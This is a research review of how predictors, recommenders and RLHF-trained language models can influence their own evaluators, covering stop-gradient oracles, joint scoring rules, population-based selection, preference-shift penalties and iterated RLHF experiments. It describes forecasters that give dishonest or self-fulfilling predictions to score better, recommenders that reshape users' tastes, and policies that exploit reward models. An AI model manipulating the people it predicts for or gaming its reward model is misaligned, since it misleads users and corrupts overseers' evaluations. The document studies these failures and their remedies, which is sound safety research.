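### Forecasters that do not aim their influence

Treutlein and Hudson apply this theory to AI oracles. They apply a *stop-gradient* to the oracle's estimate of how the world will respond to its forecast, so the training code treats that estimate as constant when computing the gradient. This amounts to a fixed-evaluator update.

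Their argument requires a *strictly proper scoring rule*, one that gives the highest expected score only to a forecast equal to the true probability. Negative squared error is an example. Let f(p) be the event's probability after the oracle announces p.

1. With a stop-gradient, the oracle looks for the best forecast while f(p) stays at its current value.
2. Because the rule is strictly proper, that best forecast is exactly f(p).
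3. The oracle therefore has no better option only when p = f(p), so every self-consistent forecast is honest.

Without the stop-gradient, the oracle also counts its effect on f. For squared error, the gradient of its score is

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1) f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response. At an honest forecast the first part is zero, but the second is zero only if p is one half or the forecast has no effect at the margin. A foresighted oracle is therefore honest only by coincidence or when an honest forecast of 0 or 1 leaves it nothing to gain.

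Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove a more general version in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if how outcomes respond to the forecast is drawn at random from a suitably varied family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the range. In 948 simulated problems with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

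Changing the scoring rule is only a partial remedy. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired. But the stakes under such rules vary exponentially, so an expert might earn millions for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

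#### Where the training code blocks the gradient

Ordinary supervised training has a built-in stop-gradient, because the developer waits for the outcome, computes the error, and adjusts the forecast while holding the outcome constant. But Treutlein and Hudson point out that a policy gradient on the same score would lead to the performative optimum. A policy gradient makes high-scoring forecasts more likely regardless of why they scored highly, including those that scored well by changing the outcome.

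Two developers could therefore use the same scoring rule and data and still create different incentives. Treutlein and Hudson note that when the score can't be differentiated directly, decoupled approval can take the place of a stop-gradient, because its approval score doesn't depend on the effects of the action taken.

#### Honest forecasts with bad results

An honest forecast can still lead to disaster. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money when they see a high forecast. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are each self-consistent, meaning that if the newspaper publishes one of them, the probability of a run matches it.

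Their formula gives a slope of 0.4 at the lowest point, 1.2 at the middle one and 0.64 at the highest. Retraining therefore moves the forecast away from the middle point, 0.6. A forecaster that starts just below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and one that starts just above it settles at 0.9, so a small difference at the start can decide whether the bank survives. Both final forecasts are honest and have the same expected squared error, 0.09.

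By the same formula, a foresighted forecaster would do best to announce that a run is certain. The probability of a run then rises to 0.946, and the expected error falls to 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best low forecast. Full foresight therefore makes the forecaster prefer a run, whereas with the stop-gradient, whether the bank suffers a run depends on the starting point.

*Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the recipient to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either answer.

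The post acknowledges that most real gifts don't depend much on predictions. Its more plausible examples involve forecasts that lead people to change their plans. If an AI predicts that a profitable company will earn nothing next year, the owner may close it and make the prediction true. The post also suggests that an AI might gradually learn which forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling, and so become skilled at manipulating people without having set out to.

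Treutlein and Hudson accept that some self-consistent forecasts are bad, and that searching for a self-consistent forecast could itself have bad consequences. They consider an oracle safest if it predicts only what it can't influence. Where influence is unavoidable, they favour the stop-gradient because it gives people accurate information and doesn't select among the self-consistent forecasts for a higher score. A developer could then confine the oracle to questions with a single, safe answer. To do so, the developer would need to know how people will respond to a forecast, and the bank run shows that the outcome can depend heavily on their response.

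### Removing the incentive through competition

Whether a stop-gradient works depends on the training algorithm. A model that searches for whichever prediction will score best may still account for its influence on the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) changes the score so that even such a model gains nothing from influencing the outcome.

Hudson starts with *conditional* predictions, where a decision maker asks what would happen after each available action rather than what will happen. A prediction can then change which action the decision maker takes, but not the outcome of a given action.

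Suppose action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports honestly, the decision maker picks A, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker picks B, the worse action, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

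To fix this, Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. The decision maker trusts the most favourable prediction for each action. If one forecaster understates A while its rival is honest, the decision maker still picks A, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is 0.22 below its rival's. If both understate A, the decision maker picks B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A. A forecaster doesn't benefit from steering the choice towards a more predictable action, because that raises its rival's score too.

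The difference matters in Hudson's example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

- A forecaster that the hospital refits fully each round alternates between predicting 90%, which brings extra care, and 20%, which doesn't. On average, 55% of the patients die.
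- A foresighted forecaster predicts exactly 70%. The patients get no extra care, and 90% die.
- Competing forecasters report 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital provides the care, and 20% die.

In this case, the decision maker gets a better result by asking a different question and scoring the answers jointly than by using either a fixed-evaluator update or a foresighted one.

#### The conditions

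Hudson proves that this works when every forecaster knows the same true probabilities and the decision maker follows a suitable rule. For example, the decision maker can trust the most favourable prediction for each action, or pick a forecaster at random and follow its advice. Averaging the predictions also works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition, but the proof doesn't extend to three or more unless the forecasters can cooperate.

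The guarantee covers the action taken, but a forecaster has no positive reason to be accurate about the alternatives unless the decision maker sometimes tries them. The list of actions must also be detailed enough to include the choices a forecaster could influence. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence the choice of meal, for example by predicting that the diner won't enjoy it and so encouraging a cheap order. A detailed list can be long, but Hudson shows that repeatedly splitting it in half keeps the number of comparisons small.

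Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule gives the guarantee for every set of preferences, so developers are unlikely to get that guarantee by accident.

Hudson tested the rule in a small simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately included the prediction's effect on the decision in the training gradient. Models without the rule became more accurate about the actions chosen but less accurate overall, and their users' results stopped improving early. Models with the rule kept improving on both measures.

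The rule also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Training a model against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as blocking the gradient, since the two methods produce nearly identical updates. Training it against a slightly different version of its own predictions worked faster and removed more of the manipulation. Hudson suggests that the small disagreements created an incentive to have the more accurate prediction's action chosen.

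These results come from one toy environment, where a known outcome determined which forecast was better. A chat assistant's answers often have no such outcome and are judged only by a rater's opinion. An assistant scored against a rival could therefore still gain by teaching the rater to prefer its style.

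## Whether side effects and outside selection bring the influence back

A policy can still influence its evaluator as a side effect when its training objective ignores that influence, and selection outside training can reward it. If a developer trains several versions of a system and keeps the one with the best results, the developer favours whatever produced those results, including changes in the users who supplied them.

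Krueger and colleagues drew attention to this kind of selection in 2020. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift can be a system's purpose. For example, a program that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer in its own data. The paper concerns learners that raise their scores by shifting the data when their designers wanted better predictions. A short training horizon can hide the incentive to do this, but a change to the training procedure can *reveal* it, meaning that learners begin to act on it more often than chance would explain.

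### Short-horizon learners under selection

The main change Krueger and colleagues studied was *population-based training*, a method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. This adds an outer loop of selection around each learner's own training.

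They built two tests so simple that a learner should act on any incentive that training reveals. In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. The high prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. A learner passes if it doesn't accept this extra error to make later predictions easier.

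The reinforcement-learning test is the game described earlier, in which defecting raises the current round's score by ½ and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round, and one that always defects scores −½. The agents train only on the current round's score, so an agent passes by defecting.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests without selection, but they often failed with it when the population was large and the intervals were short. The loss and the rewards were the same in both cases, and each learner's own training still had a short horizon.

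One reason is that the outer loop can have a longer horizon than the learners. It ranks agents by their reward in the last round of an interval, which depends partly on what they did in the round before. But agents also cooperated when the interval was a single round. In that case, selection favours cooperators because an agent's current behaviour resembles its recent behaviour. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns ½ once and −½ from then on, so it ranks first for one round and then falls behind steady cooperators, who keep earning 0.

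Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that followed a policy gradient, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one round. They also ran Q-learning with no outer loop, and in 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated. Because the agent tended to repeat its actions, it usually defected after an earlier defection, when the reward is low. A similar correlation misled Q-learning in the early work on decoupled approval. But the result depended on a special starting point, including an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a failure is possible without selection but gives little evidence of how common it would be.

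### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. An agent that cooperates still gives up ½, but the next agent in that copy gets the benefit. Cooperation therefore improves a rival's rank, so selection no longer favours cooperating.

If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. Context swapping brought failures in both tests close to the level without selection, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every round, where up to 20% of behaviour was still cooperative.

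The method assumes that the copies are similar and don't affect one another. Ten identical games easily meet that assumption, but groups of users start to differ as soon as their recommenders show them different things.

### A recommender that changes its audience

To see whether the tests predict anything about a more realistic system, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article has two effects:

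- The user's interest in that type of article always rises. This represents the finding that people are more inclined to believe claims they have seen before.
- Users of that type visit more often if the article interests them, and less often if it doesn't.

Each recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, and 20 without it. Each trial used 20 recommenders.

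Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster and shifted their interests further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Faster learning could explain some of the extra change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those under selection had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive to change their users. Equal accuracy is an imperfect control, though, because a narrower audience is easier to predict.

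In this simulation, context swapping had no clear effect on the amount of change under selection, and it slowed learning in the trials without selection. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable once the copies have diverged, because the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another.

#### Removing the incentive from the selection score

Two years later, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. They treated users' tastes, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because they considered it fair to win visitors with good recommendations. They kept each recommender's training the same but changed the score used for selection so that it no longer depended on how the recommender had altered its users' tastes. They tried the three kinds of baseline described earlier: the users' initial tastes, the tastes that random recommendations would have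 produced, and the tastes given by a simple rule in which each user's preference for their favourite topic grows a little at every step.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in tastes compared with ordinary selection. Simulating random recommendations worked slightly better than the two simpler methods. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed about as much as before, and the corrections added less than 15% to training time. This is good evidence that selection had been rewarding changes in taste, since the researchers removed only that reward.

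Context swapping eventually made tastes drift further than they did with no remedy. It looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but the changing environments also kept the recommenders from fitting one audience too closely, which later made them more accurate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt add that learners return to the same environments after a full rotation, so context swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

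#### Why accurate recommendations change tastes

Users' tastes still drifted under every path-specific objective, and they drifted somewhat even with random recommendations. In the simulation, each article shown raises the user's interest in its topic by 0.003, and the program then rescales the user's interests so that their squares add up to 1.

Suppose a user has only two interests, with strengths 0.8 and 0.6. The following calculation applies the simulation's rule to 200 recommendations.

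| Recommendations | Stronger interest | Weaker interest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Always the favourite topic | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Each topic half the time | 0.77 | 0.64 |

A recommender that always shows the user's favourite topic makes their tastes much narrower. It would do this even if it gained nothing from the change, because accurate recommendations repeat the same topic. Random recommendations also change the user's tastes, but make them more even. In the terms of the path-specific approach, the user's tastes aren't *stable*.

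The drift is built into the simulation, which Krueger and colleagues describe as an "extremely crude representation of reality", so it can't show how much real recommenders change people. But it separates two causes of drift that would be hard to tell apart in a live product. Correcting the selection score reduced the drift that selection rewarded, but no correction could remove the drift caused by showing people what they already liked.

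### Release as an outer training loop

Selection among outputs can also happen without population-based training. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that releasing a language model can have this effect. Users share the outputs that serve their purpose and discard the rest, and the next model trains on web text that includes the shared outputs. The paper gives the example of GPT-3.5, which trained on web data collected after GPT-3's release.

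The argument rests on a short proof. Let R be 1 if users keep an output and 0 if they discard it. A policy gradient that maximises the average of R follows

E[R ∇ log π(y | x)],

where x is the prompt and y the output. Discarded outputs contribute nothing, so this equals the share of outputs kept, multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over those outputs. Training a model to imitate the kept outputs follows the same average. The two updates therefore point in the same direction, although the imitation step never uses a reward. If the data also include outputs from earlier models, the equivalence still holds with different weights, which favour outputs that the earlier models were more likely to produce.

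To test the effect, Corrêa and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rovers (directing robots on Mars) and Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid). A program checked the plans in place of users. The researchers trained each new generation on the valid plans from all earlier ones, keeping the shortest when a problem had several. They ran the whole process three times.

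| Domain | Problems solved by the original model | Solved by generation 5 | Solved in all three runs, original model | Solved in all three runs, generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 154.0 | 5 | 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | 1 | 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | 9 | 60 |

Selection accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers trained on every Blocksworld output, valid or not, the fifth generation solved only 79.3 problems, even though it had trained on 4,017 outputs compared with 356 for the version with selection. Later generations also found longer plans, up to about 35 steps in Blocksworld compared with about 20 for the original model. The researchers tested each generation on the same problems that supplied its training data, so the totals partly reflect practice on those problems. But the data contained only solutions that earlier generations had found,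 so the model could not have copied answers to the newly solved problems.

Corrêa and colleagues worry that nobody writes down the reward in this loop. Users may keep outputs for reasons that conflict with a model's safety training, and a bias in what they keep could accumulate over generations.

#### How a small preference compounds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows how far such a bias could go when a model retrains only on outputs that users have picked from several candidates. The paper proves that if users choose among very many candidates and the model fits their choices perfectly, t rounds of retraining give the same result as RLHF with a coefficient of 1/t on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the penalty weakens with each round.

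For example, if one kind of answer has a reward 0.1 higher than another, each round multiplies the ratio of its frequency to the other's by about 1.105. After 50 rounds, the ratio has grown by a factor of about 148. With no fresh data, the model eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward.

The result applies to a single model that retrains on its own outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when two models train on each other's outputs, more human selection can make a model less aligned with its users' preferences.

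#### Whether release rewards influence on users

These results show that release can act as training, but not that it rewards a model for changing people. The planning experiment used a fixed program as its judge, and Ferbach and colleagues assume fixed preferences.

Whether retraining reinforces a chatbot's influence on users depends on when that influence takes effect. If the chatbot wins a user over during a conversation and the user then shares that conversation, retraining reinforces whatever won the user over. If the conversation instead changes what the user will share next year, retraining does not reinforce the chatbot's behavior for having that effect. So, with respect to lasting changes in users, training a single line of models, each on outputs that users of the previous one kept, resembles a fixed-evaluator update.

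Choosing between versions can restore the credit. Suppose a company tests two recommenders on separate groups of users like Bob, whose rating of conspiracy content goes from −100 to +100 after one showing. One version never shows the content and scores 0. The other shows it every day for reasons unrelated to Bob's later ratings. The company would drop the second version after one day, when its total is −100, but keep it after a week, when its total is +500. After a week-long test, the company would therefore choose the version that changed Bob, even though neither version had any incentive in training to change him. OpenAI also selected between versions when it released its GPT-4o update partly on the basis of users' ratings, though nothing indicates that the update had changed what users wanted.

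A company could shorten its tests, but it would miss slow harms such as users' growing distrust of clickbait. It could also score both versions by the users' original preferences, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt did in their simulation. That would work only for selection the company controls, because customers who move to a rival's product, or who share some outputs and ignore others, don't make this correction.

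#### When users change along with the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which users pick the outputs closest to their preferences, the system retrains on those outputs, and the users' preferences then move slightly towards what the system produces. If the system trains only on selected outputs, any kind of output with a large enough initial advantage takes over, and preferences settle on it too.

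They showed this with an image generator that produces ten kinds of picture. When simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But when 90% of each training batch came from a fixed, balanced set of real images, the shares of the ten kinds stayed nearly equal with either initial preference.

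The experiment provides more evidence about selection than about changes in users. From the beginning, the simulated users preferred airplanes as strongly as the model allowed, and their preferences moved by only 1% of the remaining distance each round. In further tests, Wei and colleagues found that this rate mainly affected how fast preferences drifted, and that one kind of picture took over regardless of the rate.

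Their theorem guarantees a single final outcome if the share of selected outputs in the training data is small enough. With the experiment's settings, the formula would allow fewer than one selected output in ten billion, so it doesn't explain why one in ten was safe. They acknowledge that the constants in the formula are worst-case values.

The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. The goal was to keep each of four kinds of picture at a share of at least 8%. When a balanced set of real images made up half of each batch, the four kinds had shares of 5.9% to 7.7%. A set weighted towards those kinds met the goal while making up only a third of each batch. Outside data is less reliable against people who select outputs to cause harm. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not stop such people from steering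 the model.

### Measuring and penalising influence

A developer can try to measure influence if neither the objective nor control over selection can rule it out. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose measuring it before a recommender reaches any users. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model infers how preferences changed and predicts how they would change under a new recommender.

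The developer then has to decide which preference changes are acceptable. The proposal uses two baselines that seem safe and treats large departures from them as suspect, which avoids the need for a full answer. One baseline is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur under random recommendations, which roughly approximates life without the recommender. The penalised objective is the sum of how engaging the recommendations are under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have had under random recommendations.

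The researchers tested this on simulated users who behave more predictably in some regions of preference space, which gives a recommender an incentive to shift their preferences towards those regions. The table compares recommenders that optimise one step ahead with those that optimise over a longer horizon.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
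|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Longer horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Longer horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the longer-horizon recommender concentrated users in one region, where they chose content they would originally have disliked. The one-step recommender moved them in the same direction, but less, which is further evidence that a short horizon doesn't prevent side effects. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, and engagement fell by about 30%.

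The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so its improvement shows that the optimisation worked, but it can't show that the resulting preferences were better for the users. The learned model of users also overestimated the sum for the unpenalised longer-horizon recommender, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it underestimated the harm from the one that manipulated users most. A recommender trained against such a model might find changes in users that the model fails to predict.

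A penalty of this kind also gives the recommender a reason to prevent changes in a user's tastes, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no reason to cause or prevent them. A user whose tastes have changed picks items that the old tastes rate poorly, which lowers the penalised score. The penalty can therefore restrain side effects that a path-specific objective ignores, but it risks holding people to their old tastes. Carroll and colleagues recognise this risk, so they combine several measures instead of using initial preferences alone. Their baseline of random recommendations allows some change, but it also penalises improvements that random content wouldn't have produced.

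### Whether any objective avoids both dangers

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues asked whether a better objective could avoid unwanted influence without making a system too cautious to be useful. In their model, a person has a set of possible reward functions, and the system's actions affect which one the person holds at each moment. An objective must then specify whether to use the judgment of the person now, the person later, or some other version of the person. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to make this choice.

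| Preferences used to score the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person holds at each moment | Rewards converting Bob if the horizon is long enough |
| Those the person holds at the end | Rewards converting Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Those the person held at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have held without the system | Gives up on helping the person's preferences improve beyond that |
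| Those held at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | Favours clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All possible sets, each of which must rate the system no worse than inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The designs that cut the path from action to evaluator mostly belong in the third and fourth rows. They can still change a person's preferences. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still acts on his initial preferences. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences. The change is a side effect of giving him what he asked for.

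For the first row, the paper proves a result about a simple class of problems in which influence permanently replaces one reward function with another. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon, because the initial loss stays fixed while the gains accumulate, as they did in the week-long test on Bob.

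The last row comes closest to allowing good influence while ruling out bad. It lets a tutor change what a student enjoys if the student would approve both before and after. But it forbids an action if even one version of the person would object. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, which seems right. However, the rule would also forbid a change that a therapist's patient might object to at the start but later be glad of.

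None of the eight objectives avoids both dangers in every example. This doesn't prove that no objective could, and the examples are small and constructed, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. A designer may reasonably accept an objective that fails Derek if the system only sorts email. The comparison also assumes that inaction is well defined, which is doubtful for a service that people already rely on.

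Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows the person's possible preferences and how they change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with information no real designer has. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. If only inaction satisfies every version of a person, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

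They also warn that companies have financial reasons to pursue goals other than their users' welfare. Those reasons can undo the effect of a careful training objective when a company chooses which system to release. If a company trains several recommenders to respect users' initial preferences and then releases the one with the highest engagement over six months, it has chosen by the standard in the first row of the table.

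## What repeated retraining of language models has shown

Nearly everyone who runs iterative RLHF uses fixed-evaluator updates, which leave out the steering term. In most published experiments, the policy exploits its reward model within a round, and later rounds repair part of the damage. This is milder than the round-to-round decline we should see if leaving out the term commonly caused alignment collapse.

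Whether this counts against the collapse argument depends on the claim being tested. Gauthier and colleagues define collapse to include even a small lasting shortfall from what a foresighted policy could achieve. They also make a stronger claim, that retraining reinforces the errors a policy exploits. If so, the gap between the reward model's score and the true score should persist or grow, which other groups' experiments can test.

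### Four rounds of iterative RLHF

The most direct evidence comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, in which Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi ran the whole loop four times. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, and its score counted as the true score.

In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model picked the better one. The researchers fitted a new reward model to these choices and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds and compared three design decisions.

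| Decision | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The latest round's, an equal sample from each round, or all of them | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Which score the policy maximises | The latest reward model's, the average or lowest score from all rounds' models, or the score of one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; with larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to the benefit of keeping all the data |
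| Where each round's policy starts | The original policy, the last round's policy, or a point between them | The original policy was the most reliable |

When the researchers kept all the data and restarted from the original policy, the gap between the two scores narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive at the same distance for every method of choosing the data. Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

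A narrowing gap between the reward model's score and the true score isn't enough to show that training is going well. In the earlier linear example, the two matched exactly when the output was worth only half the maximum. Here the true score rose too, which is evidence against the claim that retraining generally reinforces errors. But the average scores didn't show some of the remaining mismatch. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two scores, the mismatch grew again in every round as the policy moved far from where it began.

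The version that continued each round from the last round's policy failed badly. The policy overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy, with the same rule for choosing data, led to improvement every round. The researchers attribute the failure to falling entropy, as the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them. The feedback loop may also have contributed, because the two versions gave their reward models different answers to learn from.

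Starting each round from a policy between the original and the latest improved results on average but didn't improve the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy is therefore a useful precaution, but it also makes the experiment a weaker test of the collapse argument, because the new policy doesn't inherit the previous one's exploits. The reward model still learns from those exploits.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

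A reward model can also become inaccurate because the policy's answers have moved away from those the reward model was trained on. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) address this shift without collecting new judgments. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write.

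Suppose a comparison involves answers a and b. If π₁ is the starting policy and π the current one, the comparison's weight is

w = π(a) π(b) / (π₁(a) π₁(b)).

If the current policy writes answer a three times as often as the starting policy did, and answer b half as often, the comparison between a and b counts 1.5 times. With enough data, this weighting produces the reward model that best predicts preferences between the current policy's answers. Unweighted training instead produces the best one for the starting policy's answers, and more data doesn't change that. The two results differ only when the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, which is the same limitation that made collapse likely in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation.

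The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also changed the penalty for straying so that it kept the policy close to the previous stage's policy instead of the original. With each new reward model, they reset the optimiser and the value function, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will earn. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the results against reference answers.

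| Policy and task | Win rate with ordinary RLHF | With correction, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. In a longer test, the win rate rose from 68.6% after two stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so the gains had nearly stopped.

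These results are relevant to the steering term even though no one labelled any new answers. The weights depend on the current policy, so the policy still influences the next reward model. The policy updates ignored that influence, but quality still rose.

The weighting itself may contribute little to the improvement. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time. Adding only the resets barely changed this (60.0%), but moving only the penalty's reference point raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without changing the reward model. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues also raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a comparison whose weight was a million would count only 1.4% more than it would without weighting. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, gave no consistent improvement. None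 of the tests retrained the reward model *without* weights, so the rest of the gain might come from replacing a reward model whose particular errors the policy had learned to exploit.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a paper by a separate group, tested the method, also with Pythia 1B on summaries. The win rate was 21.0% with ordinary training and 57.6% with the correction, though the second figure comes from one run. The group's own method, which changes only how the policy trains, reached 60.0%. Much of the damage in this setting was therefore avoidable without refitting the reward model or adding foresight.

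### Retraining in products and on other tasks

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a longer series of updates to chatbots in production, intended to make them more engaging. Human evaluators preferred new versions to their immediate predecessors in 50.2–52.5% of comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted a preference for the new versions but overestimated it, at 53.6–57.6%.

Version 12 was an exception. The reward model had overfitted to the user conversations it was trained on, and the new version did worse. The developers took the sharp disagreement between scores on user traffic and internal traffic as a warning, and afterwards limited how high a reward-model win rate they would pursue. Because people were monitoring and correcting the loop, we can't tell from this record what would have happened without them.

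Retraining a reward model doesn't always stop a policy from exploiting it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. They then had a language model look for behaviour that the reward model seemed to reward wrongly and write penalties for it during training. The penalties still helped after they retrained the reward model on those behaviours. By contrast, *Cooper* (2025) reports that updating a reward model alongside the policy countered the exploitation that occurred with a fixed one. That method also used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a preference model when a task has a checkable answer.

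### Loops that cycle or narrow

Four or five rounds may be too few for some problems to appear. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens over many rounds when a policy trains directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Michael Jordan, one of its four researchers, also worked on the collapse paper, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

In their model, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(β · W), where W is the answer's average chance of beating the answers it meets in comparisons. Three settings control the loop:

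- β is the strength of the update.
- λ is the share of comparison answers that come from the current policy instead of a fixed source.
- α measures how closely the reference policy, which the penalty keeps the new policy near, follows the current policy. At 0 the reference never changes, and at 1 it is always the latest policy.

Preferences can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each preference holds with probability ½ + a, an equal mixture of the three answers is self-consistent, but the policy moves away from it and keeps oscillating when

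α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

Take 80–20 preferences (a = 0.3), β = 4 and comparisons only between the policy's own answers (λ = 1). With α = 0.5 the left side is 0.73, so small disturbances die out. With α = 0.8 it is 1.12, so they grow. Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point, for any preferences:

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where P is the table of preference probabilities and the norm measures how far they are from even. In the example the norm is about 0.52. The guarantee doesn't apply at α = 0.5 and λ = 1, but it does if 60% of the comparison answers come from the fixed source.

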